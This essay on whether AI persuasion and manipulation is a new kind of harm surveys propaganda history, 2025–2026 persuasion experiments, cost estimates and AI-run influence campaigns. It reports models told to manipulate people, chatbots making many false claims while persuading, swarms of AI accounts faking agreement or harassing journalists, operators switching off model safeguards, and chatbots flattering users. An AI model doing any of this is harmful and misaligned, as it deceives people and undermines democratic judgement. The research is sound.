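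In 1957 a market researcher, James Vicary, announced that he had flashed the words "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen of a New Jersey cinema, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by 57.5 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 per cent. The news caused a panic, and broadcasters in several countries banned the technique. Vicary, whose business had been struggling, admitted in 1962 that he had collected too little data to show anything. In 2006 a Dutch team did get people to choose a brand of iced tea by flashing its name at them, but only if they were already thirsty.

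The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to describe Chinese methods of political re-education. The idea seemed to explain why captured American airmen in the Korean War confessed to germ warfare and why 21 American prisoners refused to go home. About 4,400 others went home, so the captors permanently won over fewer than one in 200 survivors, despite having complete control over them for as long as three years. Psychiatrists and psychologists who interviewed the returning men found that the captors had used isolation, hunger, exhaustion and pressure from fellow prisoners, all of them old methods. Men who signed confessions under this treatment seldom went on believing them. The Central Intelligence Agency spent years testing drugs and hypnosis, often on people who had not consented, and found no reliable way to control anyone's mind.

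Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its chief executive boasted that it held thousands of pieces of data on every American adult and tailored messages to their personalities. When it emerged in 2018 that the firm had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users without their permission, many people believed him. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the firm and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used common techniques and that its own staff had doubted some of its claims.

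There is some evidence that matching messages to personality works. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook users advertisements that did or did not suit their personalities, and the matched ones brought up to 50 per cent more purchases. However, in the experiment that produced that figure, only 390 of the 3.1 million people who saw the advertisements bought anything, about one in 8,000. Facebook's software also influenced who saw which version, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

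### Ellul's objection to short experiments

In *Propaganda* (1962), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that real propaganda surrounds people for years, with newspapers, radio, films, posters, meetings and schools all promoting the same message. He would have found most of these experiments unconvincing, because showing one film to an isolated volunteer removes everything that makes propaganda work. Ellul also thought that modern propagandists care less about changing opinions than about getting people to act. Once someone has marched, joined a movement or denounced a neighbour, he will find reasons to believe he was right, and further action becomes easier. Questionnaires given before and after a film would not detect this.

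Some of the best evidence for Ellul's account comes from people who were children in Nazi Germany. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) analysed German surveys from 1996 and 2006. Among people who had grown up under the regime, with its schools, youth movement, films and radio, committed anti-Semites were two to three times as common as in the whole population. The propaganda had stopped half a century earlier, whereas the effect of a campaign advertisement may not last a week. Here too, the effect was greatest in districts with a long history of anti-Semitism. Rwanda partly fits Ellul's account, since most of RTLM's effect on the militias apparently came through men who recruited others face to face, though this was not true of its effect on other killers.

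East Germany fits this pattern less well. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters, so they had the fewest alternatives to official propaganda. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found that people who could watch Western television were more satisfied with the communist regime than those who couldn't, probably because it entertained them.

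Ellul's theory is also hard to test. If an experiment finds no effect, he can reply that it lacked the surroundings propaganda needs. If a whole society changes, it is difficult to separate the effect of propaganda from the effects of the police, the law and the rewards for conforming. His point about short experiments still holds, even when they find large effects. A ten-minute test doesn't show what will happen over ten years, when other people are talking to the same person. His claim that propaganda ends where simple dialogue begins may be out of date, since he based it on the inability of a mass campaign to answer back.

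### What each view can take from this record

Those who argue that AI does not make manipulation a new kind of harm can point to a century of false alarms about propaganda and advertising, and to repeated experiments in which professionals with large budgets hardly changed anyone's mind. Propaganda that did great harm usually had government backing. The familiar remedies of independent media and education seem to have helped, even in Rwanda.

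The record also gives some support to the threshold view. If messages were usually weak because people had other sources of news, firm opinions and only brief contact with the persuader, a technology that changed those conditions could have large effects even if its messages were no cleverer than an old advertisement. Persuasion also does not have to be irresistible to contribute to a disaster. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about a tenth of the perpetrators in Rwanda, or 51,000 people, would not have taken part without RTLM.

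A claim that a new technique is unusually powerful therefore needs the right comparison. An effect of two percentage points on voting intentions would be more than twice that of a typical presidential advertisement in 2016, but it would be unremarkable for an unfamiliar ballot measure. A comparison with Fox News would depend on whether the effect lasted until election day.

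## How much more efficient is persuasion by AI?

In experiments, a conversation with an AI system changes opinions more than a campaign advertisement does, and by 2026 it also changed them more than trained human persuaders could. The effect is usually one and a half to four times as large. The benefit to a real campaign is much less certain, because people have to have the conversation first, and few do unless someone pays them.

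### Effect per exposure

The largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. The most persuasive model in its ordinary form, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved the average rating by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Many participants may each have moved a little, so this figure is not the percentage who changed sides.

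Conversation accounted for part of the effect. A 200-word message written by another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more than the message did. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Different later training of the same model (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
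| Software that picks the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (freely available models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's main training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

Personal data, which caused so much alarm over Cambridge Analytica, increased persuasiveness the least. Model size helped more, but each additional 1.6 points requires ten times as much computing. A model with 100 times the computing of the leading models of early 2025 would gain only about 3.2 points over their average of 10.6. Among commercial models, which also differ in their later training, size had no reliable relation to persuasiveness. Gains therefore level off with size, though developers have other ways to make models more persuasive.

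The methods that worked best also produced many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling GPT-4o to use facts raised the number of such claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the best methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

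*Nature* published a related set of experiments on the same day, in which chatbots argued for one of the two main candidates in recent national elections. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) reported in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one voter in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, began to support the chatbot's candidate. They also reported that a short conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent American presidential elections.

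That last figure compares chatbots with advertisements that other researchers had tested on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, argued that such comparisons may not hold, and tested both in the same experiment. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants in total. The direct comparison comes from the first, run in August 2025, and concerns one issue, whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that a state charges its residents. On a scale where 0 is no support and 1 is support, four chatbots raised support by 0.203 and a campaign video raised it by 0.135. This means the chatbots won over about 20 people in 100 and the video 13 or 14.

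On a second issue, opposing a higher minimum wage, the chatbots scored 0.136. A technical fault had left the video screen blank, so the researchers adjusted an estimate from an earlier experiment and got 0.059 for the advertisement. The chatbots were therefore 2.3 times as effective as the advertisement on this issue, compared with 1.5 times on the first. But the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the chatbots may not have been more effective per minute of attention.

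The chatbots' advantage over advertisements was new. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had tested models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found them about as persuasive as human videos. The newer experiments also cast doubt on the explanation that chatbots persuade people by giving them facts. Instructing the chatbot to use facts made Anthropic's Claude more persuasive but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.204 to 0.110. Conversations in which the chatbot cited sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The most persuasive conversations were those in which it urged some action, such as calling a representative, though perhaps only because a chatbot makes such suggestions to people who are already changing their minds.

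### AI against human experts

A skilled person is a harder test for AI than an advertisement, because a person can respond to what someone says. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. British participants discussed a policy by text with either a person or one of several leading models, without learning which it was. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. They also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

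| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average effect. Among participants who initially opposed the policy position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

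Both effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was too small to detect. The AI was still ahead, but two points out of 100 is a modest result for a conversation of about 14 minutes.

The last of these experiments measured what people did, by letting participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

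AI had similarly large effects on petition signing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Emphasising facts about the issue, usually the best way to change a mind, was the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures, although it still increased signing.

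The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. This fits the older evidence that turnout is easier to change than votes. It also means a small effect on opinion does not rule out a large effect on behaviour. But signing a petition takes a minute and is free, and no one has shown effects of this size on an actual vote.

### Is the gain a gain in manipulation?

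Most of these experiments measure both honest and dishonest persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate manipulation. The team, from Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden aim of steering them towards one option. For half of these people, the researchers also explicitly instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. For the other half, they instructed it not to deceive. Afterwards they recorded changes in belief and offered participants choices that seemed to have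 real consequences, such as giving up part of their pay for a trial of the supplement.

On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did. The explicit instructions raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but the manipulative version was not significantly more successful. On investments, it was better at strengthening existing views but no better at reversing them. On health, it reversed more views than either the cards or the milder version, and the milder version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

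So manipulation sometimes helped the model and often made no measurable difference. These results also don't show that AI manipulates more efficiently than people do, because the researchers compared the model with cards, not with a skilled salesman or a fraudster. Nor could they ethically expose anyone to serious harm. The evidence that AI has become better at persuasion is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it has become better at manipulation.

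### Paid participants and one-sided conversations

The main reason to doubt that these effects would carry over to ordinary life is that participants were paid. People paid to have a conversation will read replies they might otherwise ignore, so the experiments can't show how many would choose to listen to a campaign's chatbot. Each participant also heard from only one persuader at a time, so the results can't show what happens when a rival sends its own chatbot, or when a friend dismisses the chatbot's arguments the next day.

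Although experiments that pay for people's attention overstate what an open persuader could do, those that warn people may understate what a hidden one could do. Participants know that they have joined a study, and some know that the other side wants to change their minds, while the target of a covert campaign knows neither. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a British experiment with 1,500 people, held that July, in which disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. Knowing only that it is a machine seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues found a chatbot equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

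The chatbot in the July experiment ran on GPT-5.6-terra, the most recent model in any of these studies. None of the studies covers the models that companies released late in 2026, which may well be more persuasive. Until then, the effect of leading models had grown gradually, from between 9 and 12 points in the *Science* experiments to about 13 in the contest with human experts, although the issues and participants were different.

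### Cost per exposure and per persuaded voter

AI holds conversations far more cheaply than people do. A 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid members of the public, and about £33 at the £140 an hour they paid canvassers. The computing for each of Chen and colleagues' chatbot conversations cost around 5 cents. Those conversations were shorter, but even if a longer one cost 25 cents, members of the public would cost about 15 times as much as the AI, and canvassers about 170 times as much.

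A campaign, however, also has to find someone to talk to. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. With computing, each one cost $3.68. They assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what their experiment had found five weeks after a conversation about immigration:

cost per voter persuaded by chatbot = $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

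Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the figure to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, lowered it to $48. Nearly all of this money goes to getting people's attention. If the computing had been free, the first figure would have fallen only from $74 to $73, so further cuts in the price of AI would hardly matter to a campaign that finds its audience this way.

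For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that a YouTube advertisement which viewers can't skip costs 5 cents per view in an election season. It had about the same lasting effect as the chatbot in the experiment, but they assumed that only 1 per cent of that effect would survive outside it:

cost per voter persuaded by advertisement = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

The comparison favours chatbots on the assumption that they keep all of their experimental effect while advertisements lose 99 per cent of theirs. Other assumptions change the result completely, but the researchers chose these to avoid understating the danger from AI. The 1 per cent that advertisements keep was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 experts, whose median answer was 14 per cent.

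| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |

Advertisements are cheaper than chatbots if they keep more than about 2 per cent of the effect measured in experiments. The last row probably overstates the cost of chatbots, since a person who types replies must be paying some attention, whereas a viewer can look away from a video. A more persuasive model would also reduce the cost. But the published range of $48 to $74 is best read as a low estimate of what chatbots cost, and it does not establish that they are cheaper than advertising.

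### The number of people reached

Few people accept an invitation to argue with a chatbot. When Chen and colleagues offered people a dollar to do so, 8,253 saw the offer and 73, fewer than 1 in 100, wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and produce 21,000 extra votes. The two methods produce almost the same number of votes per person reached, because the chatbot's large effect is limited to the very few people who talk to it, while the advertisement slightly affects nearly everyone who sees it. This comparison, too, uses the assumptions that favour chatbots.

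Campaigns tried AI conversations on ordinary voters ahead of the American midterm elections of November 2026. Usually a person wrote the first text message and the AI took over if the voter replied. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) describes several firms that sell this service. One of them, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and with about 50 by July 2026. Another, Vector Political, said that 5 to 10 per cent of people replied to its texts, that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied exchanged ten texts or more, and that some people talked to its software for hours.

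By the end of October the firm had sent over 3 million texts and held about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026):

35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 1.2 per cent, or one conversation for every 86 texts

This rate is lower than the firm's reply rate, perhaps because one voter can receive several texts and a reply of "stop" doesn't count as a conversation. If a text costs 3 cents, 86 texts cost about $2.60, close to what Chen and colleagues paid to start a conversation by other means. If all 35,000 conversations had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, they would have changed about 1,750 minds across all the firm's campaigns. That could matter in a very close local race, but many of the conversations were meant to find out what voters cared about rather than persuade them.

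Campaigns also used AI to make ordinary advertisements. After the vote, NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gave an estimate of at least $187 million for spending on them, more than 90 per cent of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists in the report thought the advertisements had made little difference, partly because many were absurd and obviously fake. This was their opinion and they had not measured the effect, so the losing candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements. No one seems to have published a measurement of how the text conversations affected votes either.

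These figures leave out people who consult a chatbot on their own. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey question is asked. That audience is far larger than any texting firm has reached, although no campaign controls it.

### Speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second, which makes it more than 500 times as fast per word. But participants still had to read the replies. If they read 240 words a minute, and we leave out the time they spent typing, the AI delivered about 237 words a minute and a debater about 30, so the gain in speed for the participant was about eightfold.

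To test whether this explained the AI's success, Hackenburg and colleagues made it wait about as long between messages as the debaters did and write messages of about the same length. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less.

The models were therefore more persuasive because they could say much more in the same time, not because they were better than the best people at choosing what to say in 50 words. But the number of claims probably does not explain the whole difference, since the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. Accuracy hardly seemed to matter. True and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants who heard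 more false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied.

This advantage depends on text, and it might be smaller in spoken conversation. An AI can't say 294 words aloud in a second, and a human canvasser talks much faster than he types. None of these experiments tested spoken conversation.

### The number of actors able to do it

Persuasion at this level does not require the resources of a large company. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and added their software for picking the most persuasive reply. The combination was at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Models of this size can run on a laptop, but the researchers trained the reply-picking software on more than 56,000 conversations, which few people could collect.

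Most users would not need to build anything. In August 2025, when Chen and colleagues told commercial chatbots to argue for one side of a political question, the chatbots complied in every conversation. In November they refused once in thousands of conversations. Political persuasion is legal, so there is no obvious reason for them to refuse, but their compliance means that a candidate with little money can use the same models as a rich one. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running against a Republican incumbent in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters as another way of making people feel that someone was listening to them.

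Cheap access to AI models does not necessarily spread power evenly. If both sides in a contest depend on the same few companies for the best models, those companies can influence the result by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for.

### The size of each gain

The five quantities have grown by very different amounts, and for two of them there is no good measurement.

| Quantity | Gain from AI |
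|---|---|
| Effect per exposure | 1.5 to 4 times that of campaign advertisements, and about 1.4 to 3 times that of human persuaders, in experiments |
| Cost | Perhaps 15 to 170 times cheaper than paying a person to hold the conversation, but anywhere from half to 70 times the cost of advertising per persuaded voter |
| Number of people reached | No gain shown, with about one conversation for every 86 texts |
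| Speed | Over 500 times faster at writing, and about 8 times faster at delivering text to a reader |
| Number of actors | Certainly larger, but nobody has counted them |

The Nagasaki bomb released more than 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. That jump is about a thousand times larger than any of these gains in the effect of a single message or conversation. AI's saving in labour, however, comes closer to that of one bomber doing the work of 210.

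## How could cheaper persuasion cause a new kind of harm?

AI has reduced the labour needed for persuasion far more than it has increased the effect of any one message. If it creates a new kind of harm, the more likely cause is the loss of some constraint that the need for that labour imposed. Writers on manipulation have described at least five ways this could happen.

### A salesman for every customer

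Shops charge $9.99 because many customers see it as closer to $9 than to $10. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar called such practices "market manipulation". They argued that competition pushes firms into it, since a firm that refuses may lose business to firms that don't. But every customer sees the same price tag. A salesman can judge a customer by her watch and speech, and may spot a weakness to exploit, but he can serve only one customer at a time.

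Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argued that software would combine personal and mass-market persuasion for the first time, which he called "the systemization of the personal". A personal approach then costs as little as a mass-market one and is no longer limited by a salesman's time. A salesman who talks to 20 people a day, 250 days a year, needs 200 years to talk to a million customers. He also can't rebuild the shop for each visitor, as a website can.

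One technique that Calo described is persuasion profiling. Some shoppers like to buy what everyone else buys, while others hurry when stock is running low. Software can learn which kind of shopper it is dealing with and label the same toothpaste "best selling" or "while supplies last". Suppose that a shop has 500 customers of each kind, and that each label sells to 4 per cent of the customers it suits and 1 per cent of the others:

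one label for everyone = (500 × 0.04) + (500 × 0.01) = 25 sales

the right label for each customer = 1,000 × 0.04 = 40 sales

Sales rise by 60 per cent, although neither label is more persuasive than before. Calo worried that firms would use similar methods to find people's weakest moments. If a man is trying not to snack, a doughnut shop might text him when his willpower is lowest. A florist might raise the price for a woman who has just quarrelled with her husband.

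Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, focused on how such software adapts. A nudge steers people without forbidding any option or changing their incentives much, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit in front of the cake. A speed hump is a crude nudge that slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers. Google Maps, by contrast, suggests a different route to each driver and calculates a new one if the driver ignores it. A hypernudge like this uses data on the person's own behaviour and on patterns in everyone else's, and its owner can keep the data for other uses. It can also affect many more people at once. Facebook can affect millions of users with a single change, while a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

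Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, would say that a seller who secretly steered the woman had wronged her even if she would have bought the flowers anyway at the usual price. They define manipulation as hidden influence and argue that its main harm is a loss of autonomy, the capacity to choose for reasons that one recognises as one's own. One of their cases is Uber, which told drivers who were trying to stop work that they were only $10 short of some arbitrary total, such as $330. They add that hidden influence on votes also threatens collective self-government.

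The evidence is much weaker than Calo's argument, and he admitted that he was partly speculating. In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw to test whether emotions spread between them. Hiding cheerful posts lowered the share of positive words in users' own posts by only about a tenth of a percentage point. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, giving the model information about the participant made it more persuasive by just 0.4 points out of 100. That small gain is the best objection to Calo's argument, because it suggests that knowing about a customer may not make persuading them much easier.

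An average gain of 0.4 points could hide a gain of 40 points for one person in 100, and criminals already buy "sucker lists" of people who seem easy to cheat. But nobody has shown that AI finds such a group, and researchers who looked for one among viewers of campaign advertisements did not find it. Vladeck (2014), replying to Calo, also thought regulators might be able to deal with some of the worst abuses with their existing powers. Calo himself would leave most personalisation alone, since adjusting a website to a reader's language or poor eyesight helps the reader. He wanted the law to intervene only where the firm's interests clearly conflict with the customer's.

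### Fake crowds

People treat agreement among strangers as evidence, and they are usually right to. Suppose diners are twice as likely to praise a restaurant if it is good as if it is bad. For someone who starts with even odds, ten independent recommendations make it overwhelmingly likely that the food is good:

2 × 2 × 2 × … (ten times) = 1,024 to 1

If the owner wrote all ten, the odds are still even, because he would have written them in either case. None has to be eloquent, because the reader's only mistake is thinking that ten people wrote them.

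Cheaper persuasion lets one operator control more apparent speakers. Giving each speaker a distinct and consistent personality used to take a great deal of work, so operators of older bot farms repeated themselves. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains that this repetition helped researchers and platforms catch them.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that AI removes this constraint. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can work on several platforms. Such agents could join communities that normally disagree and make it look as if they all agreed. People who adjust their opinions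 to those of their peers would then be responding to agreement that doesn't exist. A crowd can judge better than an expert only if its members judge independently, so swarms would harm the public's collective knowledge as well as the people they deceive.

A swarm could also do harm without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues describe how thousands of artificial accounts could abuse a journalist or politician, each writing in its own style and responding to what the victim does. The victim may leave public life before anyone works out that the abuse is coordinated.

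There is good evidence that people can amplify a small fake signal. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news website one fake upvote each, and those comments ended up with scores 25 per cent higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

Real operations have been less impressive. In 2023 researchers found a network of more than 1,000 Twitter accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams, which they called fox8. One of the researchers describes it in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026). The accounts chatted with one another and shared one another's posts, which led Twitter's software to show those posts to more people. The operators' program exposed the accounts when it posted ChatGPT's refusal to follow an instruction. The researchers' own bot detector could not tell the accounts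 from human ones, so more careful operators may have escaped notice.

In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that AI agents had run whole campaigns, from opening the accounts to coordinating their posts. According to the fuller text reprinted in the Indian Express under the same title, the Iranian campaign's accounts posed as ordinary people in large American cities, spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and had nearly 80,000 followers. American officials traced two other campaigns to private Israeli companies, one of which said it had only been testing the safety of AI models.

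Frenkel and colleagues called the campaigns crude. The number of followers does not show that anyone changed their mind, and some of the followers may have been bots. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, found that AI could improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that the campaigns' influence on public opinion was still in question. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slowness of human labour held back Russia's ineffective 2016 operation on Twitter, and that AI would help remove these limits. But a larger and livelier set of accounts might still reach mainly people who already agree with them.

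### Propaganda without propagandists

Schelling thought that the effort of killing by hand gives killers time to stop, and the effort of writing thousands of false messages a day might similarly restrain propagandists. The staff of a troll farm can refuse an order, get tired of the work or talk to a reporter. Lyudmila Savchuk spent about two months at Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2015, then gave its documents to journalists and sued it, helping to make the agency famous.

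AI increases the output of each worker, so an operation needs fewer of them. Suppose that each employee has a 1 per cent chance of talking in any given year:

chance that nobody talks, with 400 employees = 0.99^400 ≈ 2 per cent

chance that nobody talks, with 5 employees = 0.99^5 ≈ 95 per cent

Operations would become more secretive and last longer, and a government could run campaigns its own staff would have found disgusting. Voters and courts would find it harder to hold anyone responsible.

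Propagandists have begun to use AI to save labour. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that adopted AI, and Schroeder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such tools can increase output without making it less credible. Propagandists also use AI for planning and office work. According to The Indian Express' *How Iran-linked users put Claude AI to work tracking US Navy warships*, three accounts linked to Iranian government propaganda organisations used Anthropic's Claude to produce campaign plans, manuals, false identities and databases of targets, and to turn government bulletins into material in at least six languages. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes operators linked to China using AI to draft their internal reports. *Cheap Tricks*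 (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated.

Automation also exposes an operation to the company that supplies the AI, since a troll farm that relies on a commercial chatbot reveals its plans to a foreign company every day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company found state propaganda institutions among its users, disrupted their activity and passed information to the authorities and other companies. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a fake think tank, and it covered the operators' internal reporting as well as what they published.

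Operators can avoid this by downloading a model and running it themselves. In 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* listed as an open question whether propagandists would need specially built models. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns of 2026 used downloadable general-purpose models, mostly with the safeguards switched off. But small, automated organisations can leak too. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) drew on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be building AI influence operations for Hong Kong and Taiwan. A Lawfare podcast about the same documents described a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day and builds psychological profiles.

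The more serious objection is that workers never restrained propaganda much. The Internet Research Agency went on employing hundreds of people for years after Savchuk left. Broadcast propaganda needs few workers, and RTLM's small staff could reach much of Rwanda. The need for labour mostly limited propaganda that answers people individually, so removing that need matters most when someone also wants to run a fake crowd or many private conversations.

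### One adviser for millions

A mistake or political slant in a chatbot's advice can reach millions of people at once. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours one evening in September 2026 discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. It also describes voters who use chatbots for local races because the local press has shrunk. A friend or a local editor can advise only a limited number of people, and different advisers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

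Suppose that 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55 per cent chance of getting it right.

| How people decide | Chance that each voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 55% | 99.9% |
| All follow one adviser | 55% | 55% |
| All follow one better adviser | 80% | 80% |

In the last row every voter has gained from taking advice, and none has reason to complain. Yet the electorate now gets one question in five wrong, up from about one in 1,000. The example is artificial, since real voters are never fully independent and many political questions have no right answer. But it shows that advice can improve each person's judgement and still make the collective decision worse.

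Even a weak slant could also matter because the audience is so large. The lowest survey estimate is that 8 per cent of American adults, or about 21 million people, have used AI for election information. A shared slant that changed one vote in 200 among them would change about 100,000 votes, without anyone paying to reach those voters.

It is less clear whether chatbots share a slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge political answers from 24 models. They saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the leading models, though a perceived slant may not change how people vote. Chatbots differed a good deal in their answers to factual questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which tested seven chatbots before the midterm elections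 of November 2026. When asked how and when to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that the way the researchers connected to Claude might have bypassed some safeguards, but the researchers said they had got similar results through the ordinary website.

Because the chatbots differ in these ways, a voter can compare their answers. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, told NPR that he checks one chatbot's answers against another's. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, thought this was better than asking the same chatbot twice but had seen no evidence that it works. Comparing answers can't reveal an error that all the chatbots share, and all seven commonly cited betting markets when people asked who was winning a race.

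Outsiders can also exploit such shared weaknesses. Campaigns now write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, which copies pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

The best objection is that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is using them. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". NPR's reporters posed as liberal and conservative voters, and four of the five chatbots they tried eventually gave each supposed voter a list of candidates who matched their politics. If chatbots repeat every user's own opinions, they don't push everyone towards the same views, although users may become more sure of themselves without learning anything.

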